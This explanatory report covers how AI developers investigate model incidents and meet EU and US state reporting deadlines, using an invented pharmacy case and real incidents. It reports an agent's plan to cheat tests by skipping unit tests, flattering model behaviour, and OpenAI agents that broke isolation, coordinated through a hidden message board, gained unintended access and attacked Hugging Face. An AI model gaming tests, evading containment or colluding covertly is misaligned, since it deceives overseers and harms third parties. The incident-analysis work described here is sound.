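# What an AI developer can establish within days of a model incident

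## What a model incident is and what has to be diagnosed

A model incident is an event in which an AI system's behaviour caused or could have caused harm, or went outside what its operators had authorised. Diagnosing one means establishing what the system did, whom it affected and why. AI developers, the companies that train and supply the models, often have to do this quickly because some laws require a report within 72 hours or 15 days. Software engineers and security teams have investigated failures under pressure for decades, but AI systems are harder to diagnose because their behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers that nobody wrote by hand, and asking the same question twice can produce different answers.

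Most definitions start from harm. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, wrote the one that the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, now uses. An AI incident, on their account, is an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four kinds of harm:

- injury or other damage to people's health, including mental health;
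- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment, which takes in financial loss.

Misuse counts as use, so a developer can't exclude an event from the definition just because the customer ignored the manual. EU officials want their reporting rules to fit with the OECD's work, according to the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025).

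Perset and Aranda use a separate term, AI hazard, for events that could plausibly have led to harm but didn't, including near misses. A model incident covers both these events and those that did cause harm, because on the first day an investigator often can't tell which kind it is. Whether a wrong answer hurt somebody depends on whether the person acted on it, and the developer may not learn that for weeks.

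The term also covers unauthorised behaviour that harmed nobody. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) mentions an OpenAI agent (an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools) whose written reasoning contained a plan to cheat an evaluation by skipping the unit tests. The OECD's definition is broader in one respect, because it includes harm done while building a system, such as training on proprietary data in breach of copyright. In such cases the system has not yet misbehaved, so there is no behaviour to diagnose.

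Legal duties mostly apply to a smaller class of incidents. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, quotes the EU AI Act's definition of a "serious incident", which covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The OECD's definition is similar. Both require that the AI system led to the harm, so nobody can classify an event as a serious incident without taking a view on its cause. The EU AI Act accepts a "reasonable likelihood" of a causal link, but some diagnosis still has to come before the decision to report.

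### An invented case

The following case is invented. A pharmacy chain offers a medication assistant, a chat service that runs on a developer's general-purpose model. The assistant tells some patients to double a missed dose, which is advice that medicine leaflets commonly warn against. One of those patients ends up in hospital. In the previous ten days three things changed:

- the developer released a new model version;
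- the pharmacy edited its system prompt, the standing instructions that precede the user's input in every conversation;
- the drug-database tool, which the assistant consults for facts about medicines, changed its response format.

The assistant held 200,000 conversations in that time, or about 20,000 a day.

The three changes are obvious possible causes of the bad advice, but their timing is only weak evidence. One of them may have caused it, or two may have caused it only in combination. The assistant may also have been giving the same advice at a low rate for months, and the hospital patient's case may only have been the first that anyone noticed.

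### The parts of a deployed system

A patient who types a question into the assistant sees only a chat window, but the system behind it has several parts, which different organisations control.

| Part | What it is | In the pharmacy case | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers learned in training that determine how a model responds | The new model version | Developer |
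| System prompt | Standing instructions at the start of every conversation | The text that the pharmacy edited | Deployer |
| Scaffolding | The code around the model that assembles its input, carries out its tool calls and handles its output | The code that hands the database's answer to the model | Deployer, sometimes the developer |
| Tools | Outside programs and data sources that the model can call | The drug database, with its new response format | The tool's supplier |
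| Memory | Whatever the system keeps from earlier turns or sessions and feeds back in | The patient's earlier messages | Deployer or developer |
| Serving stack | The hardware, compilers, routing and sampling code that run the model for users | The machines that answer the pharmacy's requests | Developer or a cloud provider |
| Deployer | The organisation that builds the model into a product or service | The pharmacy chain | |
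| User | The person who gives the system its task | The patient | |

One company can be both developer and deployer, as Anthropic is for its programming assistant, Claude Code. In spring 2026, users complained for weeks that the assistant had got worse. Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, summarized Anthropic's later account, which attributed the problems to three faults in the "harness" (another word for scaffolding) rather than to the models. Users who saw only the chat window would naturally have suspected the model. In one case, Anthropic had meant to clear the model's older reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour away. A bug caused the software to clear it again on every following turn, which made Claude seem forgetful and repetitive.

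System prompts can do as much damage. Ezell and colleagues describe how, in May 2025, a change to the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok led it to bring up an alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Tool failures can be harder to notice. They give the example of a customer-support agent that normally looks up a customer's order history but falls back on generic advice when a usage limit blocks the lookup. Nothing crashes, and the customer gets a fluent answer that doesn't draw on their order history.

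At the pharmacy, for example, the scaffolding might have been written for the old response format and silently dropped a warning field from the new one, leaving the model to answer from an incomplete entry. It would be hard to attribute the fault to the tool or the scaffolding alone, and the model would arguably share it, since a more cautious one might have declined to advise without the warning.

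The evidence is scattered in the same way. The pharmacy knows when and why it edited the prompt, and the developer knows what went into the new model version, but possibly neither knows about the database's new format. Only the patient knows what she did after reading the answer. Ezell and colleagues point out that developers and deployers hold information that outside reporters of an incident lack, such as a model's reasoning traces, while only the user may know some details of their own accounts, settings and permissions.

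### Six tasks

"Finding out what happened" covers at least six separate tasks.

1. Detect. Somebody notices that something may be wrong. At the pharmacy this could be a hospital doctor, a relative, a pharmacist or an automatic monitor.
2. Confirm. Investigators check that the event took place as described. They need the transcript in which the assistant gave the advice. They also need evidence that the patient followed it and that the extra dose did the damage, and that evidence sits in medical records which the developer can't open.
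3. Contain. Somebody stops the harm from continuing.
4. Attribute. Investigators establish which component, change or person contributed to the failure.
5. Measure the extent. They work out how many users, requests, systems or outside parties the failure affected, here among 200,000 conversations.
6. Explain. They work out why the contributing component produced the behaviour, well enough to predict when it would happen again.

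The numbering is not a schedule. Containment in particular can come very early, because it does not need a known cause. The pharmacy can switch the assistant off within minutes of a credible complaint, or block every question about missed doses, without any theory of what went wrong. European data protection regulators expect the same of companies that lose personal data: the EDPB's *Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR* (2023) advise containing a breach at the same time as assessing its risks. (The EDPB is the European Data Protection Board, and the GDPR is the EU's data protection law.)

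Rolling back differs from switching off. If the pharmacy, the developer and the database supplier all undo their recent changes, the bad advice stops only if one of those changes caused it. If the fault is older than ten days, patients keep receiving the advice while everyone believes the problem is fixed. If the advice does stop, nobody can tell from the simultaneous rollback which change was responsible.

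A developer can also attribute a failure to a particular change without yet being able to explain it. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model excessively flattering. The failure could be attributed to that update, but Ezell and colleagues stress that the reason it had this effect "was not obvious even to OpenAI". The company hypothesised that several changes to training, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, may have combined to cause the problem. An accurate report that named only the update would have given engineers very little help in avoiding a repeat.

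Extent and attribution depend on each other. The pharmacy can start counting immediately by searching its transcripts for advice to double a dose. If investigators later trace the fault to the change in database format, they can narrow the search to conversations in which the assistant consulted the database after that change. Until they know the cause, the count is provisional, and a report should call it an estimate.

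Confirming that there was a problem was hard in the Claude Code case. Anthropic began looking into complaints in early March 2026. At first it could not distinguish them from the normal variation in user feedback, and neither its own staff's use of the product nor its evaluations (standardised tests of the model's performance) reproduced the problem. According to the software news site InfoQ (2026), staff were using different builds from the public, the memory bug appeared only in sessions that had gone stale, and the tests covered too little to reveal a 3% drop in quality. It is debatable whether a decline in coding quality is an incident in the OECD's sense, but the case is still useful because the company published dates.

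Anthropic's investigation began before two of the three faults existed, according to dates that gu-log (2026), a personal site, quotes from the company's postmortem (its written account of the failure). On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning that the model does before it answers, and it reversed this on 7 April. The memory bug appeared on 26 March, and Anthropic fixed it on 10 April. On 16 April the company added a system prompt instruction telling the model to be less wordy, and it withdrew this on 20 April. An investigator who had confirmed and fixed the first fault would still have seen complaints coming in, and could reasonably have doubted a correct diagnosis. Anthropic noted that each change affected a different slice of traffic on a different schedule, and that together they looked like broad, inconsistent degradation.

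### Four dates

Because the tasks finish at different times, an incident has no single date. Four in particular get confused.

The date of occurrence is when the behaviour first happened. For the pharmacy, this is the date of the first conversation in which the assistant told a patient to double a dose, which nobody knows until someone has searched the transcripts. The hospital admission is only the first *known* consequence. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out the OECD's reporting form. The only date among the form's 29 items is the "date of first known occurrence", which allows for earlier occurrences not yet discovered. That item is optional.

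Detection is when somebody first notices the incident, and that person may not work for the developer. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face disclosed that it had detected a breach and that an autonomous AI agent had carried out the attack from end to end. Five days later OpenAI supplied the attribution, announcing that the agents were its own and had acted in unanticipated ways during an internal evaluation. Each company must have known somewhat before it made its announcement, so an outsider can't work out the true intervals from the announcements alone.

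Awareness has a legal meaning, and deadlines run from it. The EDPB regards a company as "aware" of a data breach once it has a reasonable degree of certainty that a security incident has compromised personal data. A first complaint does not always meet that standard. The company may first carry out a short investigation, during which the deadline period has not yet started, but it must begin promptly and risks a finding that it failed to notify if it delays.

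Under the EDPB's guidelines, a company can also be aware of a breach without knowing everything that happened. In the EDPB's example, a company loses a USB key with unencrypted data on it. The company may never learn whether a stranger read the files, but it became aware when it realised that the key was gone. These guidelines concern personal data, so they apply to AI incidents only by analogy, but they show that a regulator can place awareness well after the first suspicion and long before any explanation.

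With two companies involved, the deadline also depends on whose awareness counts. Under the EU AI Act, the outer limit of 15 days runs from when the provider (roughly, whoever supplies the system) "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the serious incident. On that wording, the 15 days might start when the pharmacy learns of the incident, before the developer has heard about it. In data protection law the roles are reversed, and a company that has hired a contractor to process its data counts, in principle, as aware of a breach once the contractor tells it.

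The date of explanation is when investigators can say why the failure happened. It usually comes last, and some incidents are never explained. The time a developer took to explain a failure depends heavily on which earlier date the count starts from. For example, Anthropic published its account of the Claude Code faults on 23 April 2026, 50 days after the first harmful change and seven days after the last one.

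## What the laws ask for at 72 hours and at 15 days

Four sets of rules, two from the EU and two from American states, set a deadline for an AI developer's first report. The deadlines are hard to compare because each period starts from a different event, and some of those events can't occur until somebody has done part of the diagnosis.

*Article 73* of the EU AI Act covers high-risk AI systems, a legal category that includes tools for hiring and credit scoring. *Article 55* covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. A voluntary code of practice supplies the deadlines for these models, and *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a guide from the law firm act legal, sets them out. California's SB 53 (its incident section is reproduced in the legal database Counsel Stack) and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE)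 Act* both cover frontier models. The RAISE Act defines these as broadly trained, general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train.

| Rules | Deadline for the first report | What triggers the report | Incomplete first report |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Awareness of the serious incident; the report is due sooner if the provider establishes a causal link or its reasonable likelihood | Allowed, with a complete report to follow |
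| EU code of practice | 15 days; 10 for a death; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 2 for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | A causal link to the harm or, at least for deaths and infrastructure, a reasonable suspicion of one | In effect yes: updates every 4 weeks, then a final report within 60 days of resolution |
| California, SB 53 | 15 days | The developer discovers the critical safety incident | The developer may amend its report later |
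| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | The developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred, or learns facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that it has | The developer may amend its report later |

Both states add a shorter deadline for emergencies. Once a developer finds that an incident could soon kill or seriously injure somebody, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

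### Which rules already apply

Article 73 may have little practical effect before the end of 2027. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. It is less clear whether Article 73 was also delayed. In September 2026, an online copy of the EU AI Act still gave the article's start date as 2 August 2026. But Article 73 binds only providers of high-risk systems, so if the rules that define this category also start in December 2027, nobody will have to report anything under it until then.

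The guidance on Article 73, which the Act required the European Commission to issue by 2 August 2025, is also late. The Commission published a draft and a reporting template on 26 September 2025, and its website still offered only those drafts in May 2026. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance* gave 2 August 2026 as the date from which a final version should apply, but the Commission does not appear to have published one. Spain's AI supervisor has issued its own guide to reporting serious incidents, which Mondaq's *AESIA's Specialised Technical Guides To Support Compliance* describes. The Commission's draft is still the best evidence of how European regulators will interpret Article 73.

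The rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Article 55 itself only requires a developer to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The deadlines in days come from the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) drafted for the Commission. A developer that has not signed the code must still report serious incidents, but has no fixed deadline.

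New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment replaced the original text and moved the start date to 1 January 2027. A large developer (one with annual revenue above $500 million) that fails to report an incident risks a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents but don't face this penalty.

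### How much diagnosis each trigger needs

Under Article 73, a provider must report a serious incident immediately once it has established a causal link between its system and the incident, or the reasonable likelihood of one. In any case, it must report within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident. A provider that finds a probable link on day 4 therefore has to report on day 4, while one that is still undecided can wait until day 15. For a death, suspicion of a causal relationship is enough to require an immediate report.

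Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), the link between a malfunction and a harm is "causal" if the harm would not have occurred, or probably would not have occurred, without the malfunction. Indirect causes count. In one of the draft's examples, a system misreads a medical image, and a physician relying on that reading chooses the wrong treatment, which injures the patient.

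This test does not require knowing which component failed. For the pharmacy, the only question would be whether the bad advice put the patient in hospital. So a provider can reach the Article 73 trigger after confirming the incident, well before attributing or explaining it.

The question is harder for the developer of a general-purpose model, because the incident must be linked to its model. The model wrote the advice, which would probably be enough under a test that accepts indirect causes, though the developer could argue that the pharmacy's prompt or the database tool was to blame. The draft guidance expressly excludes general-purpose models, so the question remains open.

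*EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) objects that the draft assumes that each incident comes from a single system and a single occurrence. It cites pricing algorithms in Germany's fuel market, which reacted to one another and pushed prices up without explicit coordination. In such a case, each provider could truthfully report that its system had worked as designed. The objection is strong for agents because they increasingly act on other agents' outputs.

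The severity of an incident can be as uncertain as its cause. The two-day limit for critical infrastructure applies only when the disruption is irreversible, and after two days an operator may not know whether it can restore its records or replace a damaged part. Under the draft, the provider should file an initial report even if it is still unclear whether the disruption is irreversible.

California's period runs from "discovering" the incident, a word that the incident section of SB 53 does not define. A developer could therefore argue that it discovers a critical safety incident only when it knows that the event meets the legal definition, which might be long after it first saw the behaviour, though that would be a risky argument to make to a regulator.

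New York's wording closes most of this gap. The 72 hours run from the developer's determination or from the moment it learns facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief". The belief test depends on the facts a company holds, so the company can't postpone the deadline by delaying its determination. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) presents the two as alternatives, and the act doesn't specify which one prevails when they fall on different days. Presumably the earlier one does, since the belief test would otherwise have no effect. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) describes New York's standard only as "reasonable belief", which is probably how it will work in practice.

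What the developer must reasonably believe is another matter. The New York State Senate text recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

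The deception category does not require an injury, and it excludes evaluations designed to provoke the behaviour. It also requires the most diagnosis. If an agent switches off a logging process, for example, the transcript may not show whether it was hiding its work or freeing disk space. Investigators could have every relevant record within an hour and still lack grounds for a reasonable belief that the model was deceiving anyone.

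A 72-hour law can give a developer more time to file than a 15-day law if its trigger requires more diagnosis, because the statutory period starts only when the trigger is met. A developer that needs 20 days to reach a reasonable belief has until day 23 to file under New York's 72-hour law. If the same developer discovers what California defines as an incident on day 1, it must file there by day 16.

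Some events never trigger a reporting duty. In September 2026, independent researchers claimed that OpenAI agents had targeted RubyGems, an online registry of software packages, in May and tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the attempted exploit. A Commission spokesperson then confirmed that the company had filed no formal report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The law may not have required one, since it is not entirely clear how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it.

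Accounts differ on whether OpenAI reported another case. Between 11 May and 2 July 2026, thousands of agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems used DseWiki, a German wiki for software developers, as a noticeboard. ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026) reports that on 7 September a Commission spokesperson, answering questions about the wiki, confirmed that an incident report from OpenAI had arrived but declined to give the date. Eleven days later Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had not reported the wiki case. In the quoted remarks, the spokesperson did not say which incident the report covered. It may have been the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI did report.

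Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, assumes that the report was about the wiki and doubts that the Act required it, since nobody died and critical infrastructure kept running. He suggests that the code makes such voluntary reports easier because signatories recognise that reporting an incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing". New York's act similarly preserves a large developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible. Hennis also points out that the code expects developers to consider near misses when they reassess risks, although the reporting duty covers only serious incidents. Many model incidents will therefore stay in a company's internal records.

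### What a report must contain

The two states require the same four items. The code requires more, and the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting* (2025) lists its main contents. Article 73 specifies no fields for the first report, but the Commission's draft template has five sections, beginning with administrative information and data about the system, according to OlarteMoure's *How to report serious AI incidents*. After reporting, the provider must conduct an investigation that includes a risk assessment and corrective action.

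The last column of the table is an interpretation. The laws themselves do not sort their fields in this way.

| Field | Required by | Kind of answer |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the incident | SB 53, RAISE Act | Fact |
| Short, plain description of the incident | SB 53, RAISE Act | Fact |
| Whether the incident was associated with internal use of a frontier model | SB 53, RAISE Act | Fact |
| Reasons the event qualifies as a critical safety incident | SB 53, RAISE Act | Causal judgement |
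| Timeline | EU code | Fact; the start may be an estimate |
| Affected parties | EU code | Estimate |
| Harm caused | EU code | Causal judgement |
| Chain of events | EU code | Causal judgement |
| The model's involvement | EU code | Causal judgement |
| Root cause analysis | EU code | Causal judgement |
| Corrective actions | EU code; Article 73 investigation | Fact |
| Administrative information and system data | Article 73 draft template | Fact |
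| Risk assessment | Article 73 investigation | Estimate |

Three of New York's four categories require that something caused death, injury or other harm, so a developer that fills in the field for reasons under one of those three has taken a position on cause. How many of these fields a developer can answer in time depends on the steps of the diagnosis.

Neither state requires a root cause. In New York, a developer can comply fully by filing four short answers at 72 hours and never explain the failure, because amending the report is optional. In the EU, a signatory of the code must submit a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Article 73 requires a complete report after an incomplete one but sets no deadline for the complete one. These staged reports are easy to confuse, and act legal criticises the Commission's template for lacking a clear field that marks a report as initial,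 intermediate or final.

Outsiders will have trouble judging how accurate the American first reports turn out to be, because California and New York both exempt them from public records requests. California will publish anonymised, aggregated information once a year from January 2027, and New York from January 2028.

Article 73 also restricts the investigation by requiring the provider to inform the authorities before it alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The European Commission's draft treats software updates, configuration changes, overwritten datasets and modified log files as possible alterations. Rolling back a recent change, the usual way to contain a software failure, is also a configuration change and could fall under this rule. The provider does not have to wait for permission, though, so a short message before the rollback would be enough.

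### The triggers applied to the pharmacy

Most of these rules would not cover the pharmacy's medication assistant, even if its advice did put a patient in hospital.

The two state laws are aimed at much larger harms. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* puts California's threshold for a catastrophic risk at fifty deaths or a billion dollars in damage. New York's threshold is death or serious injury to more than fifty people, or more than a billion dollars in damage. Sixty patients in hospital would not be enough on their own, because the harm must also involve expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evasion of human control. Both states also cover loss of control that causes bodily injury, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025)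 lists for SB 53. New York's definitions do not explain "loss of control", but wrong advice in reply to a patient's question is hard to describe that way.

Under the draft guidance on Article 73, a hospital admission counts as serious harm to health. But the article applies only if the assistant is a high-risk system. If it is high-risk because it qualifies as a medical device, the reporting duty under Article 73 covers only infringements of fundamental rights, and the injury itself presumably falls under medical device law. That leaves Article 55 and the code, which apply only if the developer's model carries systemic risk. The developer then has 15 days to report serious harm to health.

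Whether or not the laws cover this incident, a hypothetical timeline shows how far apart the triggers for the 72-hour and 15-day deadlines can be. The hospital doctor calls the pharmacy on day 0. The pharmacy finds the transcript on day 2 and sends it to the developer on day 5. On day 8 the hospital tells both companies that the extra dose probably caused the admission.

- Under Article 73 the report is due on day 8, when the causal link becomes reasonably likely. Without the hospital's message, the outer limit would be day 15 if the pharmacy became aware at the doctor's call.
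- Under the EU code the report is due by day 20 if the 15 days run from the pharmacy's message to the developer.
- Under SB 53 it is due by day 20 if the developer discovered the incident when it received the transcript, or by day 23 if discovery had to wait for the hospital.
- Under the RAISE Act it is due by day 8 if the transcript was enough for a reasonable belief, or by day 11 if it was not.

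The developer hears nothing before day 5. If the 15-day period under Article 73 starts when the pharmacy becomes aware of the incident, a third of it has passed by then.

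## Recovering what the system saw and did

The transcript that the pharmacy sends to the developer on day 5 shows the patient's question and the assistant's answer. The model also received the system prompt, the patient's earlier messages, the entry from the drug database and perhaps notes from a previous session. To repeat the conversation under the same conditions, the developer needs all of that text in the same order and the model's settings.

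### What an exact rerun needs

Ezell and colleagues list the records investigators need to explain or reconstruct an agent's failure. The table below draws mostly on their list and adds who usually holds each record and how it can be lost.

| Record | Who usually holds it | How it can disappear |
|---|---|---|
| Full assembled input: the system prompt, the user's messages and everything the scaffolding added | Deployer, which assembles it; developer, which receives it | Deletion schedule; zero-retention contract; a deployer that saved only the visible chat |
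| Exact model version | Developer | The developer withdraws the version or locks it away |
| Sampling settings, such as the temperature (how much randomness goes into the choice of words) and the random seed | Deployer for the settings it chose; developer for the rest | Nobody logged them |
| Memory contents | Deployer or developer | Later sessions overwrite them |
| Retrieved documents | Deployer, if it saved copies; the owner of the website or database | The owner edits or removes the page |
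| Tool calls and results | Deployer; tool provider | The tool provider follows its own deletion schedule |
| Timestamps | Each party, by its own clock | The log gives only the start and end of a run |
| Environment state: files, permissions, accounts, database contents | Whoever runs the environment; the user for personal accounts and settings | A container (a temporary, sealed-off computing environment) expires or resets; ordinary use changes the data |

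The visible conversation is a poor substitute for the full input sent to the model. The Claude Code bug of spring 2026 cleared the model's older reasoning on every turn, but a user scrolling back could still have seen a conversation that looked complete. Only a record of what the scaffolding sent to the model would have shown that the reasoning was missing.

For this reason, Ezell and colleagues recommend logging the inputs and outputs of every component, including filters and any second model that checks the first one's answers. At the pharmacy, that would mean saving the database's response both as it arrived and as the scaffolding passed it on. If the scaffolding dropped a warning field, an engineer could discover this by comparing the two copies. With only the second copy, the engineer would see no sign that the entry had ever contained a warning.

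Investigators also want the model's written reasoning. It is mostly useful as evidence, because the model writes new reasoning on each rerun, and Ezell and colleagues caution that written reasoning doesn't always match the process that produced the answer.

The state of the environment is probably the hardest thing to recover after an agent incident, because agents change their environment as they work. Suppose an agent misreads a folder name and deletes a customer's files. The folder is now gone, so a rerun in that environment would start from different conditions. Ezell and colleagues therefore ask developers to keep details of a tool's state before, during and after the agent uses it, such as the contents of a shopping cart. Even thorough logs can have gaps, such as browser snapshots that may not show whether the user or the agent accepted a data-collection policy in an earlier session.

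Tool providers can fill some of these gaps. Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) write in *Visibility into AI Agents* that a deployer's log is better for understanding how a tool affected the agent's overall behaviour, while a tool provider's log may contain more information about the effects of the tool itself. When people run a downloaded model on their own machines, no deployer sees the inputs and outputs, and a tool provider's log may be the only one outside the user's control.

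### How long the records last

OpenAI and Anthropic delete many of the records they hold for business customers after about a month. These customers mostly use the models through an API, an interface that lets one company's software send requests to another's.

OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default. The logs may contain prompts, responses and the results of automatic classifiers that look for misuse. Some features also need to store data, for periods that vary widely. The Responses interface for generating text stores its output for at least 30 days by default, while the chat completions interface generally stores nothing beyond the monitoring log. Conversations that a customer saves through a third interface stay until the customer deletes them. How much evidence survives an incident may therefore depend on which interface the deployer's engineers chose months earlier,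 for unrelated reasons.

Anthropic similarly deletes API inputs and outputs automatically within 30 days, with exceptions for legal duties and for enforcing its usage policy, according to its page *How long do you store my organization’s data?* Its *API and data retention* goes further, stating that Anthropic does not retain conversation content by default, except for Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5 and 5.1, which require 30 days of retention. For consumers, according to *How long do you store my data?*, Anthropic removes a conversation from its storage within 30 days after the user deletes it.

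Phrases such as "up to 30 days" and "within 30 days" set a maximum retention period, so an investigator who arrives on day 20 can't assume that the record still exists. The rule for the Fable and Mythos models is more useful because it sets a minimum, as does OpenAI's "at least 30 days" for stored responses.

Some customers have zero-retention contracts, under which the developer does not store prompts or responses once it has returned the answer. Both companies reserve exceptions, but the exceptions mostly concern misuse:

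- Anthropic still keeps the results of its safety classifiers, and it may keep the inputs and outputs of a flagged session for up to two years.
- OpenAI can withdraw zero retention for particular models and customers when it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. It must notify the customer in writing, and it may then keep content that its classifiers flag.

Wrong advice about a missed dose would probably not trigger a misuse classifier, since both the patient's question and the answer seemed ordinary. Under zero retention, the developer might therefore have a record that the classifier flagged nothing, but no copy of the conversation. Ending zero retention afterwards wouldn't recover it.

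Some data also goes to other companies. When a model calls an outside tool, the tool provider's policy applies to whatever it receives. When a customer uses Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud service, the cloud company processes the data, and even the compulsory 30-day records stay in that company's environment. How long container data lasts depends on the developer. OpenAI deletes it when the container expires, whereas Anthropic may keep it for up to 30 days.

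Keeping conversations for 30 days can be too short even when the legal deadline is 72 hours or 15 days, because deletion runs from the date of each conversation and the legal deadline starts much later. Suppose the pharmacy's developer keeps every conversation for 30 days, and the earliest of the three changes came ten days before the hospital doctor's call. On the day of the call, the logs still cover the 20 days before that change, so the developer could check whether the assistant was already giving the same advice. When the developer hears of the case five days after the call, logs from only 15 of those days are left. Twenty days after the call, the last of them are deleted, and the developer can no longer compare the assistant before and after the change.

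Suspending deletion is therefore one of the most valuable early steps, and a developer can take it before having any theory of the cause. Ezell and colleagues similarly propose keeping complete logs for a default period and extending that period whenever an investigation needs it.

Articles 19 and 26 of the EU AI Act set a longer minimum for high-risk systems, requiring providers and deployers to keep automatically generated logs under their control for at least six months. The logs must record events relevant to risk and monitoring, which may be much less than a full transcript. These duties are part of the postponed high-risk rules, so they don't yet help an investigator.

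### What six days at OpenAI recovered

The best public evidence on how complete an AI company's records are comes from the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on six days of work at OpenAI's premises. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which researches AI safety. They studied agents that OpenAI had intended to isolate from one another during a hacking test. The agents found an internal store of software packages that they could all reach and used it as a message board.

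The investigators made three visits, and OpenAI gave them more data each time.

| Visit | Transcripts | Message-board entries | Estimated share of relevant activity in the transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, later about 285 | About 150,000, later 1.2 million | Unknown at the time |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | 1.2 million | Roughly 30% |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | 1.2 million | A little over 90% |

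Most of the 1.2 million entries were fragments of files that the agents had split up to post them. The investigators sorted the entries into about 6,000 files and 63,000 separate messages. The transcripts were hard to review because many ran to millions of tokens (words or pieces of words).

OpenAI had chosen the first 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web address or of the vulnerabilities the agents used. To find out how much this search had missed, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. Fifteen of the messages were about the attack. The investigators could trace only three of these, though OpenAI later traced six. OpenAI then repeated the test with about 300 messages clearly about the attack and traced 25% of them.

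For the third visit, OpenAI searched instead for the message board's location, which returned nearly every agent that had used the board. Repeating the same random test, the investigators traced 93 out of 100 messages to the exact action behind them, and six more to the agent that was probably responsible. The method is worth copying because it measures completeness against a separate set of records. Without the message board, the investigators would have had much more trouble noticing that their first selection was too small.

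The timeline suggests that a 15-day reporting deadline could be hard to meet. OpenAI announced on 21 July that the agents were its own. Fifteen days later, the outside investigators were starting their second visit and had data on less than a third of the relevant activity. OpenAI's staff had direct access to its systems and may well have known more. But when the investigators asked on 3 August for broader data, OpenAI told them that reconstructing and sharing all of it would take substantial additional time.

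Even the final set of transcripts had gaps. Some ended too early, and others lost activity when a container reset. The investigators estimate that these resets removed 3–4% of what the agents did after finding the board. A reset also returned the agent's memory to an earlier state but left its posts on the board. One agent found messages under its own name and reasoned about having no memory of sending them.

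The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct those times with the time and computing power available. The investigators instead found moments when an agent had learned the real time, for example by running a date command, and estimated the times in between. In about 139,000 tests on known times, the median error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes of the correct time. However, the tests favoured stretches where known times were close together, and the worst estimate was off by about nine hours. Many of the known times existed only because the agents had gained internet access that OpenAI hadn't intended them to have, so there would have been fewer to estimate from in a properly sealed environment.

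OpenAI lost some of the evidence while repairing its systems. On 4 July the agents' heavy traffic caused an outage in the software store. OpenAI began a security investigation the next day, and on 6 July it switched to a clean version of the store, which wiped every message on the board the agents were then using. The outside investigators saw only one transcript from before the wipe. OpenAI attested that the investigators had missed no critical steps between 26 June and 6 July, but they had no records to check this against. Switching to a clean system was a sensible response to agents that had gained administrator access, but backing up the old store first would probably have preserved the messages.

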